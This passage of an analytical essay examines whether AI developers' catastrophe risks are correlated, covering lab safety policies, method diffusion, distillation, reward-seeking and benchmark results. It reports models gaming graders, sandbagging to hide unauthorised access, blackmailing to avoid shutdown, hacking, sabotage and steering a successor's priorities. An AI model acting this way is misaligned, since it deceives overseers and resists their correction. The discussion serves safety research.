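If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. The company also promises to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers.

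In an appendix, Anthropic commits to delaying a "highly capable" model in two situations until its safety measures are strong enough. A model is highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The first situation is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, though this commitment lapses if Anthropic loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong case that its model is safe.

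Neither commitment covers the case in which a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then, but it does not commit to doing so. This gap follows directly from the replacement argument, since this is the case in which a rival is most likely to cause the harm anyway. It may also be the most realistic case, because one careless competitor is enough to keep the second commitment from applying, and a lead of a few months may be too short for the first to apply.

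These commitments may soon matter in practice. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic said it had met the automation threshold, based on what it expects from future models. Anthropic did not think Claude Mythos 5.2, then its newest released model, had crossed the threshold, but it called that assessment uncertain.

OpenAI's clause also appears to be still in force. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported the company's August 2026 announcement that it was rewriting its framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for the company's newer practices as work in progress. OpenAI does not seem to have published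 a replacement by early December.

OpenAI has chosen to slow down without waiting for its rivals. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes pauses in internal training and says the company held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

European rules leave some room for competitor clauses. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, separates security measures from safety measures. Williams and colleagues write that the code's sixth commitment appears to let a company compare its security risks with those of openly available models. They find it less clear whether a company may do the same for safety risks.

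## The view that a developer matters through the technology all developers share

Developers created the technology they share and keep changing it, whereas the first two views treat it as given. If most of the risk comes from a shared cause, a company may affect total risk much more through what it changes in everyone's systems than through its own product. Amodei's claim that Anthropic makes other companies safer is one version of this view. The same reasoning can count against a company, because one that popularises a dangerous method makes its rivals' systems more dangerous too.

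This influence does not require an agreement between companies. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that the properties that make AI systems safe or unsafe can be correlated even if developers never coordinate.

### Changing the odds for everyone

In the two-state model, total risk depends on q, the probability that the shared technology is unsafe:

total risk = q(1 − 0.09^5) + (1 − q)(1 − 0.99^5) ≈ 0.049 + 0.951q

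Each percentage-point change in q therefore changes total risk by 0.95 points. A developer whose research lowers q from 10% to 9% reduces total risk by slightly more than the 0.87 points it would remove by withdrawing. If the research raises q to 11%, total risk increases by 0.95 points.

| Change | Total risk | Difference from 14.41% |
|---|---|---|
| One developer withdraws | 13.55% | −0.87 points |
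| q falls to 9% | 13.46% | −0.95 points |
| q rises to 11% | 15.36% | +0.95 points |
| One developer halves its own chance of failure in both states | 13.98% | −0.43 points |
| All five developers halve their chance of failure in both states | 11.75% | −2.66 points |

A safety improvement therefore does about six times as much good if the developer publishes its method and all the others adopt it.

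A company that defends its work in this way must also count the risk from its own system. If it takes part and lowers q by one point, total risk is 13.46%, compared with 13.55% from the other four developers if it had never existed. The company therefore has to lower q by at least 0.91 points to offset the risk its own system adds. If it takes part and raises q by a point, it adds 1.8 points to total risk, about twice what its system would add on its own.

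An organisation that could do the same research without building its own system would reduce total risk further, to 12.6%. The case for building one therefore depends largely on whether useful safety research requires a company to build the most capable models, as Anthropic's policy suggests.

The comparison also depends on how much of the risk is shared. In the variant where q is 5% and each developer's own risk is still 10%, withdrawing removes 4.3 points of risk. Lowering q by one point removes 0.74, and lowering it to zero removes 3.7. In that case, no improvement to the shared technology could reduce risk as much as withdrawing, unless it also reduced the failures that occur when the technology is safe.

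If the unsafe state stands for a fact about how a training method behaves, no developer can change that fact. A developer can lower q only by repairing the method or by getting others to use a different one that is more likely to be safe. Nobody has measured how far any one company can do this. There is better evidence on whether methods spread at all.

### How methods spread between developers

Much of what goes into a language model comes from outside the company that trains it. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of text. The innovations were used in two models with unusually detailed documentation, Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek developed only five of the 17 innovations in its own model,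 and even that may overstate its share, because developers tend to cite their own colleagues. Both models used five of the 36, including the transformer and AdamW, a procedure developed by academics in Germany for adjusting a network's weights.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Progress common to all developers cut the computing power needed to reach a given score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. Differences between companies explained 14% to 18% of the variation in performance, so companies have valuable techniques of their own. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that they may keep some innovations from the rest of the industry. A company has more reason to keep a method secret if the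 method makes its product better than if it only makes the product safer.

Safety methods can spread between competitors in different countries. Anthropic introduced one such method in *Constitutional AI* (2022), and DeepSeek described using the approach in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). A model criticises and revises its own answers, and AI feedback replaces many of the human ratings that developers would otherwise collect. According to *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025), people need to write only about ten principles for the AI to apply. DeepSeek used the model's own votes as the feedback and found that this aligned the model better and greatly improved its results on subjective evaluations, though those evaluations did not measure the risk of catastrophe.

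The French company Mistral has also adopted a training method from DeepSeek. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. The standard approach uses a second model, often as large as the first, to estimate the expected score. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), instead has the model answer each question several times and compares each answer's score with the group's average, which saves a great deal of memory. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in its DeepSeekMath project, according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025). Mistral used a modified version for the models in *Magistral* (2025) and used GRPO again in *Ministral 3* (2026).

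Mistral dropped part of the method, a penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of the model. It did so because its models moved a long way from the copy anyway and keeping the copy took too much computing power. A developer that publishes a safety method likewise cannot be sure that others will keep the parts that make it safe.

When a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, other developers can build on the model itself as well as the idea behind it. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes how DeepSeek used 800,000 samples produced with its R1 model to train versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. The resulting models combined one company's weights with another's training data, and could have inherited flaws from either.

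Staff who change companies also take knowledge with them, including knowledge of what failed, which companies seldom publish. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, cites a report that Meta hired Ruoming Pang from Apple with a pay package worth more than $200 million. Meta would be unlikely to offer that much to someone whose knowledge was useful only at Apple.

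Felstead also lists ways for companies to share safety work deliberately, such as testing one another's models, exchanging alignment methods and agreeing on technical standards. OpenAI and Anthropic have already evaluated each other's models in a pilot. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025 but has published few details of how it works. Felstead thinks fear of antitrust law may hold companies back, even where the law would permit them to cooperate. In 2024, Anthropic asked US regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination they allow.

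Shared tests and standards can themselves cause several developers to fail at once. If all five developers rely on the same test and it misses a dangerous behaviour, all five may release systems with that behaviour.

Sharing can also speed up the development of dangerous systems. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) finds that people who can see the best existing solutions advance them through small improvements. People without access must surpass solutions they cannot see. A published method that makes models both safer and more capable could therefore lower q while giving everyone less time to prepare.

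The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches a different result for an extreme case in which every company immediately publishes all its capability research. No company can then get ahead, and each one's research raises the danger for all of them equally, so they have much less reason to hurry. In Gan's illustrative scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. With complete and immediate publication, they would slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly, taking 69 months with a 6% chance of catastrophe. Gan notes that real publications are delayed, omit some private research and also reach foreign rivals.

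### Learning from another developer's system

Developers also affect one another by revealing how the shared technology behaves. The figures already given for this effect in the two-state model come from Bayes' rule. It multiplies the earlier probability of a hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, then divides by the overall probability of the evidence. If the first developer's system fails:

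probability that the technology is unsafe = (0.10 × 0.91) / 0.10 = 91%

probability that the next system fails = 0.91 × 0.91 + 0.09 × 0.01 = 82.9%

If the first system runs safely:

probability that the technology is unsafe = (0.10 × 0.09) / 0.90 = 1%

probability that the next system fails = 0.01 × 0.91 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 1.9%

If the risks were independent, the next developer's risk would be 10% in either case. Correlation makes one developer's withdrawal less useful, but it also means everyone else can learn more from that developer's experience.

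This is an argument for staggered deployment, in which developers release their systems one after another. Suppose each failure would kill a different million people. If all five developers deploy at once, the expected number of deaths is 500,000. If one goes first and the other four abandon the technology if it fails, the expected number falls to 168,000. If the risks were independent, the same policy would lower it only to 460,000.

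Staggering alone leaves the chance of at least one catastrophe at 14.4%, because the first developer's failure does its damage before anyone can learn from it. If that failure would kill everyone, staggering achieves nothing, so the first trial has to be one that people can survive. Suppose it is a contained test that harms nobody and reveals exactly how the system would behave in use. If all five developers give up the technology after a failed test, the chance of catastrophe falls to 4.4%.

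The other developers also have to hear about failures. Suppose the percentages in the running example described serious near misses, and companies concealed half of them. If the first developer reported nothing, the next one's risk of a near miss would be 6.2%, compared with 1.9% if companies reported every near miss. Concealment therefore hides failures and also makes a good safety record less informative.

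Felstead lists sharing incidents and near misses as one way companies could cooperate, since it would help them avoid repeating one another's mistakes. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, suggests that governments could make it easier for competing developers to report incidents and share information.

### Weaker systems as evidence about stronger ones

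These calculations assume that the first system and the next are equally capable. In practice, the next one is usually stronger, and a weak system's safe behaviour may be little evidence that a stronger one is safe. Suppose a weak system would fail 2% of the time if the technology is unsafe and 1% if it is safe. When the weak system runs safely, the risk from a strong one falls only from 10% to 9.9%.

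Dung and Mai describe several reasons to expect this. A safety technique may stop working above a certain level of capability. A system may behave well only in situations that resemble its training. A capable system might also pretend to share human goals until people can no longer correct it, so its good behaviour during testing would not show that it was safe.

Gan's scenario shows how misleading a quiet period could be. It includes both the danger of having existing models in use and what Gan calls step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Three-quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three of the 18 months. If the first 15 months passed without a catastrophe, the chance of one in the remaining three would still be 65%. Gan's figures are illustrative, and the timing of the hazard is an assumption.

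Developers can learn from a failure even when a success would not be informative. In the example with the weak system, a failure would raise the estimated risk of a strong system to 17%. Developers therefore have more reason to stop after a near miss than to relax after a safe release. They learn more from a series of safe releases if each system is only slightly more capable than the last.

### Whether someone else would have published it

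The main reply to this third view is that the shared technology may itself be overdetermined. If a rival was about to publish the same method, a company that publishes first hardly changes what everyone ends up using.

If r is the probability that someone else would have published the method in time to make the same difference, the company's expected effect is its apparent effect multiplied by 1 − r. If a method lowers q by one point and r is 90%, publishing it lowers total risk by only about 0.1 points. The same formula applies to methods that raise q, so a company cannot take full credit for its safety research while excusing a dangerous publication by calling the idea inevitable, unless it has evidence that the two cases differ.

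AI researchers have argued over this in the case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Critics said that safety researchers who developed RLHF had helped make chatbots such as ChatGPT commercially successful, and so had sped up the race to build more powerful AI. Paul Christiano, who had worked on the method, defended the research in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, arguing that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF and that it was increasingly certain that someone would have used RLHF anyway.

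One critic pointed out that no other laboratory focused on capabilities, except perhaps Anthropic, had set up its own RLHF system between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Christiano had suggested that the OpenAI researcher John Schulman would have developed something similar. The critic replied that Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have dropped the work if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI. The next likely inventor would not necessarily have gone ahead, since the same arguments might have persuaded both inventors to stop.

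Another critic said that if RLHF was inevitable, Christiano's work on it could have done no good either. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters". Christiano, who had not studied the matter closely, guessed that advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, which is a small effect for such a famous product.

Broader evidence on simultaneous discovery is hard to interpret. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, searched 36,113 submissions to a leading AI conference for influential pairs of papers that made the same advance independently in the same year. Of the 162 candidate pairs that passed the filters, only four were on the same topic. Such discoveries seem much rarer in AI than in physics. This might mean that few AI ideas have a second inventor close behind, or, as Huang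 suggests, that AI researchers post their work online so quickly that a second team often cites the first and builds on it. In that case, the second team might well have published the idea if the first had not, but the search could not detect this.

The overdetermination claim is most convincing when an idea is an obvious next step, several groups are already working on it, and companies can profit from it. Even then, timing can matter, because a safer method may arrive too late to help if everyone has already built on a dangerous one. Suppose a rival would have published the same safety method six months later, and there is a 20% chance that developers commit to an unsafe technology during those months. Publishing earlier then provides a fifth of the method's full benefit, or 0.19 points if the method lowers q by one point.

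Even if someone is certain to find an alignment method, the choice of method can also matter. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven ways they might fail. RLHF, feedback from AI and training strong models with weaker supervisors shared five of the seven weaknesses, so it may make little difference which of these becomes standard. Representation engineering, which finds and alters the patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty, had only two. A developer that persuaded others to add it could change the conditions under which all their systems fail.

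The methods that would make the most difference may be the hardest to spread. Constitutional AI improved DeepSeek's results and GRPO saves memory, so companies had commercial reasons to adopt both. Dung and Mai are more hopeful about Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. They expect it to be considerably less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, and doubt that private companies would accept the lower capability. They suggest that publicly funded projects could develop it, since these face less pressure to keep up with competitors.

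## How shared data, architectures and training methods could produce shared dangerous behaviour

The two-state model assumes that some fact about the shared technology could make most developers' systems fail, but it doesn't specify that fact. A dangerous tendency could come from training text, the transformer architecture, other AI models' outputs, reinforcement learning or weaknesses in safety techniques. Such a tendency would make developers' risks correlated only if the same source produced it in several developers' systems.

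### Overlapping pre-training text

A model that learns to predict text also learns to imitate the people who write it or appear in it, including cruel and dishonest ones. Later training teaches the model to act as a helpful assistant but does not erase the other characters, and further training on some narrow tasks can make the model act like one of them.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes experiments in which Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. It suggested that a bored user try random expired medicines, and it named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. In a follow-up, the researchers trained a model to use 19th-century names for birds, and it began expressing 19th-century views about women.

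Researchers call the first result emergent misalignment. Dung and Mai cite later work that traced it to patterns the network learned during pre-training, which are linked to "evil" characters. If that is right, any company whose model was trained on much the same text could accidentally cause the same change, perhaps with a batch of flawed training examples.

The original experiments used mainly OpenAI's models, so extending their results to all companies is still an inference. Some wider evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which recounts that models from across the industry sometimes took badly misaligned actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Overlapping training text could explain this, because the public web contains many stories about machines that resist being switched off, but so could similar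 training after pre-training. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare models that differ only in the text they learned from.

### The transformer architecture

A network's architecture affects which patterns it learns easily, so two networks with the same architecture might have similar weaknesses even if they learned from different data. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on a very small scale, with three groups of networks that recognise handwritten digits. Networks in the first group differed only in their random starting weights, those in the second also differed in their training data and settings, and those in the third differed in architecture as well.

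The researchers then estimated how many different altered images it would take to fool most of each group. Fooling the group with mixed architectures took substantially more images than fooling either of the other two, so its members shared fewer weaknesses.

Results from digit recognisers are weak evidence about catastrophic failures, because these systems have no goals and cannot deceive anyone. Companies also greatly change their models' behaviour through training while keeping the same basic design. A shared architecture therefore seems more likely to give systems the same blind spots than the same goals.

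### Distillation

A model trained on another model's outputs can copy its faults along with its skills. This may happen even if the developer deletes every output that visibly shows a fault.

Cloud and colleagues (2025) used a harmless trait to demonstrate the problem. They gave a model a preference for owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on those numbers. The second model developed the same preference, although the numbers had no visible connection to owls. The effect appeared when both models started from the same base model, but generally not when they started from different ones.

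The mathematics of a single small training step shows why. Suppose the teacher and the student start with identical weights, and that giving the teacher the trait shifts its weights by a small amount d. Let J be the matrix of how much each output on the number task changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by ηJᵀJd. The part of that movement that points in the teacher's direction is proportional to:

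d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|²

If a student model and its teacher start from the same weights, learning to imitate the teacher on any task moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, unless the teacher's own training left its outputs on that task unchanged. If that training moved the teacher's weights in the direction in which the trait grows fastest, the student acquires a little of the trait. The argument fails if the two models start from different weights, because the same shift would then affect each model differently.

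Most leading companies pre-train their own models, so traits should pass in this hidden way mainly between one company's successive models, or between developers who build on the same published weights. Visible faults, however, can pass between any two models. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimated that groups of language models trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 or a Claude model shared more weaknesses than the models they were fine-tuned from. This matters most for open models, since developers routinely fine-tune them on the outputs of a few leading systems.

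### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high score from the process that grades a model's attempts, and this can include motives as well as skills. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* gives the example of an AI rewarded for picking up trash. Training strengthens the circuits that make it reach for nearby trash, but would also strengthen a circuit that makes it do whatever it expects will be rewarded.

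Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, worked out how fast such unintended traits spread. Let s measure how strongly an answer shows the trait, and let ω be the factor by which one training step multiplies that answer's probability. The average level of the trait was E[s] before the step and is E[ωs] after it. Because the new probabilities must still add up to 1, the average of ω is 1. So:

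change in the trait = E[ωs] − E[s] = E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s] = Cov(ω, s)

A trait spreads if it is more common in the answers that training makes more likely, whether or not it helped to produce them. The Price equation describes this change, and also describes how natural selection changes the average value of a trait in a population. The equation has a second term if the same answer can score differently on the trait after a training step, as may happen when researchers measure a trait inside the network.

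Suppose 10% of a model's answers rely on guessing what the grader wants. These succeed 80% of the time, compared with 50% for other answers. If a training step makes every successful answer 10% more likely, the share of guessing answers rises to 10.6%, even though nobody set out to reward guessing.

Soubki and colleagues tested the formula on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a hint, and the model earned a reward only for correct answers. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. The formula closely predicted this change.

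The Price equation follows from the rules of probability, so it holds in any laboratory, whatever its values. Which traits spread depends on what each laboratory's graders reward and which traits its model already has. A trait that never appears in a model's answers cannot be selected, so shared pre-training text may supply tendencies that reinforcement learning later strengthens.

#### Reward-seeking

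Reward-seeking is the trait that has received the most attention. A reward-seeking model works out what its grader will reward and does that, even if its developers want something else. *Physics of RL*, an analysis based on a toy mathematical model, suggests that reward-seeking becomes more likely as training becomes more varied, and that more variety can offset a lower starting rate of reward-seeking.

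Training on many kinds of task can favour reward-seeking, or trying to please the grader, because it can help with almost all of them, while a habit useful for one task is strengthened only by that task. Suppose a company runs 1,000 rounds of training. If it spreads them evenly over ten tasks, a habit specific to one task gets 100 rounds of practice. If it spreads them over 1,000 tasks, that habit gets one round, while reward-seeking could still get all 1,000. Companies all have commercial reasons to train on many kinds of task, so they share an incentive to train in a way that favours reward-seeking.

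Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model whose goal is its grader's approval usually behaves the same as one whose goal is to do the task properly. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and in the other's these preferences were swapped. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

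The researchers did this with early and late versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after reading that the grader rewards finishing tasks | Broke the promise after reading that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In 14 coding tests, later versions also sided with the grader more often on trivial style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Their choices between users and OpenAI's leaders changed comparatively little, so later versions had not simply become more responsive to any document they read.

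Højmark and colleagues argue that a reward-seeking model, which behaves well only to win approval, could become dangerous when nobody is supervising it or when its supervisors can no longer correct it. Wider testing might not reveal the problem, since a competent reward-seeker would also pass the tests.

#### Whether it would happen in other laboratories

The o3 results come from one company and from models without safety training. Højmark and colleagues also collected evidence about Anthropic's models. Early in its training, Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader might check. A version of Claude Mythos that had accessed the correct answers without authorisation deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders grew during training, and the model earned less reward when researchers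 suppressed the internal pattern behind that reasoning.

Schoen, a co-author of the study, argues that Claude behaves better than the o3 versions because of its safety training, and that early versions of Claude without it show a similar pattern of cheating. A commenter in the discussion of *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* went further and guessed that the incentive to get reward currently outweighs differences in how companies train their models' characters.

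Safety training does not always remove the behaviour. METR, which evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated in the same set-up.

Anthropic has also produced this kind of behaviour on purpose. According to Astral Codex Ten, its researchers trained a version of Claude, nicknamed Hacker Opus, on the most flawed tasks they could find, including tasks that rewarded cheating. When they recreated the conditions in which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hacker Opus also resorted to hacking. This suggests that similar flaws in training can produce similar behaviour in two companies' models. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* likewise reports that models often learned to exploit loopholes in four kinds of training game without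 being told to.

It is less clear how far the misbehaviour spreads beyond graded tasks. Hacker Opus refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet, unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. The results were more worrying in an earlier Anthropic experiment, in which Hubinger (2025) and co-workers taught a model about ways to cheat and then trained it on some of the company's real coding tasks. The model learned to cheat, and also cooperated with malicious people and attempted sabotage, including in the code for the experiment itself. If Hacker Opus is typical, different companies' systems might fail together only in situations that look like a graded task.

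#### Different starting points

The same training method can also produce different results in different laboratories. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that how much a behaviour spreads during reinforcement learning depends on how common it was beforehand and how much the reward favours it. The developers used this to predict which behaviours would spread, and changed the reward to suppress some of them, such as unnecessary formatting. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a related "rich-get-richer" effect, which makes a model's state before reinforcement learning especially important.

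Suppose each stage of training multiplies the odds of reward-seeking by ten. The table compares three developers. The first two have models that start with different odds, and the third has repaired its graders, so reward-seeking gives its model no advantage.

| Stages of training completed | Starts at 10% | Starts at 0.1% | Starts at 10%, repaired graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% | 10% |
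| 2 | 91.7% | 9.1% | 10% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 90.9% | 10% |

After two stages, the first two developers' models look so different that an observer might conclude they have little in common. After four, both are mostly reward-seeking. A better starting point only delays this change, whereas repairing the graders prevents it. Real graders have flaws that developers may not notice, so the third column is the hardest to achieve.

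### Shared safety techniques

Developers could still avoid failing together if their safety techniques caught these problems in different ways, but Dung and Mai's comparison of seven techniques gives reasons to doubt that the techniques would. The seven are human feedback, AI feedback, representation engineering, Scientist AI, weak-to-strong training, debate and iterated amplification. In weak-to-strong training, weaker supervisors train stronger models. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems, and developers use the combined result to train a stronger one.

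The next table lists the conditions that could defeat the seven techniques.

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear cases |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost of safety, such as a less capable model | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate | Scientist AI |
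| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, representation engineering | Iterated amplification |
| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
| Narrow training causes emergent misalignment | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate | None |
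| Checking a task is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate | None |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI | None |

Dung and Mai see promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because only the last condition would make both fail. But they know of no leading model trained with debate, and whether it works in practice is an open question.

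These are theoretical judgements, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory. In their table, they rule out deception and collusion as weaknesses of iterated amplification, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. They do cite one relevant experiment, from 2024, in which researchers gave a model a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. Human feedback, training on good examples and training against deliberate attempts to provoke the model could not remove the trigger, even in combination.

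#### What shared weaknesses do to layered defences

Companies often rely on several layers of protection, so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose a company uses three techniques that each fail 10% of the time. There is a 5% chance of a condition that defeats all three, such as early deception. Otherwise each technique fails independently with probability 5.3%. The chance that all three fail is:

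0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ = 5.0%

If the techniques failed independently, the risk of them all failing would be 0.1%. Because they share a weakness, the risk is 5.0%, and adding seven more techniques with the same weakness would leave it at 5.0%. Adding a single technique without that weakness would reduce it to 2.5%, even if that technique failed half the time. Dung and Mai therefore suggest that researchers should often favour a less reliable technique if it fails under different conditions.

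Layers also change how one company's risk relates to another's. Suppose five developers all use the same techniques, and the condition that defeats those techniques arises for all five or for none.

| Techniques each developer uses | Each developer's own risk | Correlation between two developers | Total risk | One developer's marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 0.47 | 27.5% | 4.0 points |
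| Three | 5.0% | 0.997 | 5.1% | 0.01 points |

The extra layers greatly reduce total risk by preventing most of the failures that would affect only one company. The remaining failures would affect all five. As the layers make each company safer, the companies' remaining risks become almost perfectly correlated, and one company's withdrawal would barely reduce the total risk.

AI companies' training techniques differ. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* contrasts OpenAI's and Anthropic's methods. OpenAI's researchers rewarded a model for particular traits, such as truthfulness, in realistic conversations, and it improved on 44 of 53 tests. Anthropic trains its models on a written constitution that explains why some behaviour is better. The two methods have not yet been compared directly. Both still depend on good behaviour carrying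 over from training to new situations, which Dung and Mai identify as the most widespread weakness among the techniques they analyse.

### Ten models in 35 workplace scenarios

Current models behave very differently in the same situation, which is the best evidence against a strong shared tendency. *AM-BENCH* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from five companies in 35 scenarios, five in each of seven fictional workplaces. In each scenario, an AI agent doing routine work discovers both a threat to itself or its goals and an opportunity to respond improperly.

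In one scenario, an insurance agent called ARGUS has to process the expense claims of an employee who wants it shut down. ARGUS could assess the claims fairly or retaliate by flagging them as suspicious. Each model went through every scenario 25 times, for 875 results per model.

| Model | Company | Average rate of misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google DeepMind | 54.6% |
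| Grok 4.20 | xAI | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 33.1% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | OpenAI | 18.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | OpenAI | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.2% |

No two models had the same pattern of weaknesses. When the researchers removed both the threat and the opportunity, every model's rate of misbehaviour fell to 1.3% or less. Rates also fell between successive models from the same company, from 7.0% to 0.2% for Claude Sonnet and from 12.5% to 4.2% for GPT, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to better alignment and safety techniques. So whatever these companies' training has in common does not make their models misbehave at the same rate.

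#### Different rates can still be correlated

Suppose one model misbehaves in 60 of 100 scenarios and another in ten. If their failures are independent, both will misbehave in about six. But the first could also misbehave in all ten scenarios where the second does. Each model's overall rate would be the same either way. Because the rates are so different, even this complete overlap gives a correlation coefficient of only 0.27, so a modest coefficient doesn't rule out a strong link.

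The averages limit how often joint failures can occur, because two models cannot fail together more often than the safer one fails. Claude Sonnet 4.6 misbehaved in about two of its 875 runs, so all ten models would very rarely fail at once in these scenarios.

The appendix to *AM-BENCH* gives each model's results in each scenario, which are needed to measure the correlation, and these show some overlap between companies. In the legal scenarios, most model families misbehaved most often when a threat conflicted with the agent's assigned goal, though GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not. In healthcare, one scenario reliably led the GPT-5.4 models and Grok 4.20 to misbehave. The agent in that scenario had lost access to patient data and could protect its performance score by booking a convenient specialist who might be the wrong one.

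A correlation calculated from these results could be too high, because another model, GPT-5 mini, judged all the responses and may have misjudged some scenarios in the same way for every model. A human expert checked 105 of its judgements and mostly agreed with them. The scenarios also involve ordinary workplace misconduct, which may be a poor guide to catastrophic failures by more capable systems.

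A low rate may also overstate a model's safety if the model recognises that it is being tested. The researchers tried to prevent this by making the scenarios realistic, but did not always succeed. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that its planned replacement might be a test, and still wrote instructions for its successor to adopt Gemini's priorities. A more cautious model might have behaved well only because it suspected a test.

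Even if the differences between companies are real, one unusually safe company would hardly lower total risk in the two-state model, because if the shared technology is unsafe, the other four would almost certainly produce at least one failure.

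## Experiments on whether separately built systems make the same mistakes

Nobody can observe how often several developers' AI systems would cause a catastrophe together, but researchers can measure how often separately built systems make the same ordinary mistakes. Software engineers began doing this in the 1980s, hoping to make aircraft and nuclear reactors safer through N-version programming. In this method, several teams write programs for the same job without talking to one another, all the programs run at once, and the system acts on the majority answer. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a million.

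That calculation assumes that teams working separately make unrelated mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that this is unlikely even if the teams never communicate.

### Hard and easy inputs

Eckhardt and Lee imagined drawing programs at random from all those that programmers might write for a given job. The share of these programs that fail on input x, θ(x), measures how difficult x is. If two teams work separately, their programs fail on x independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)².

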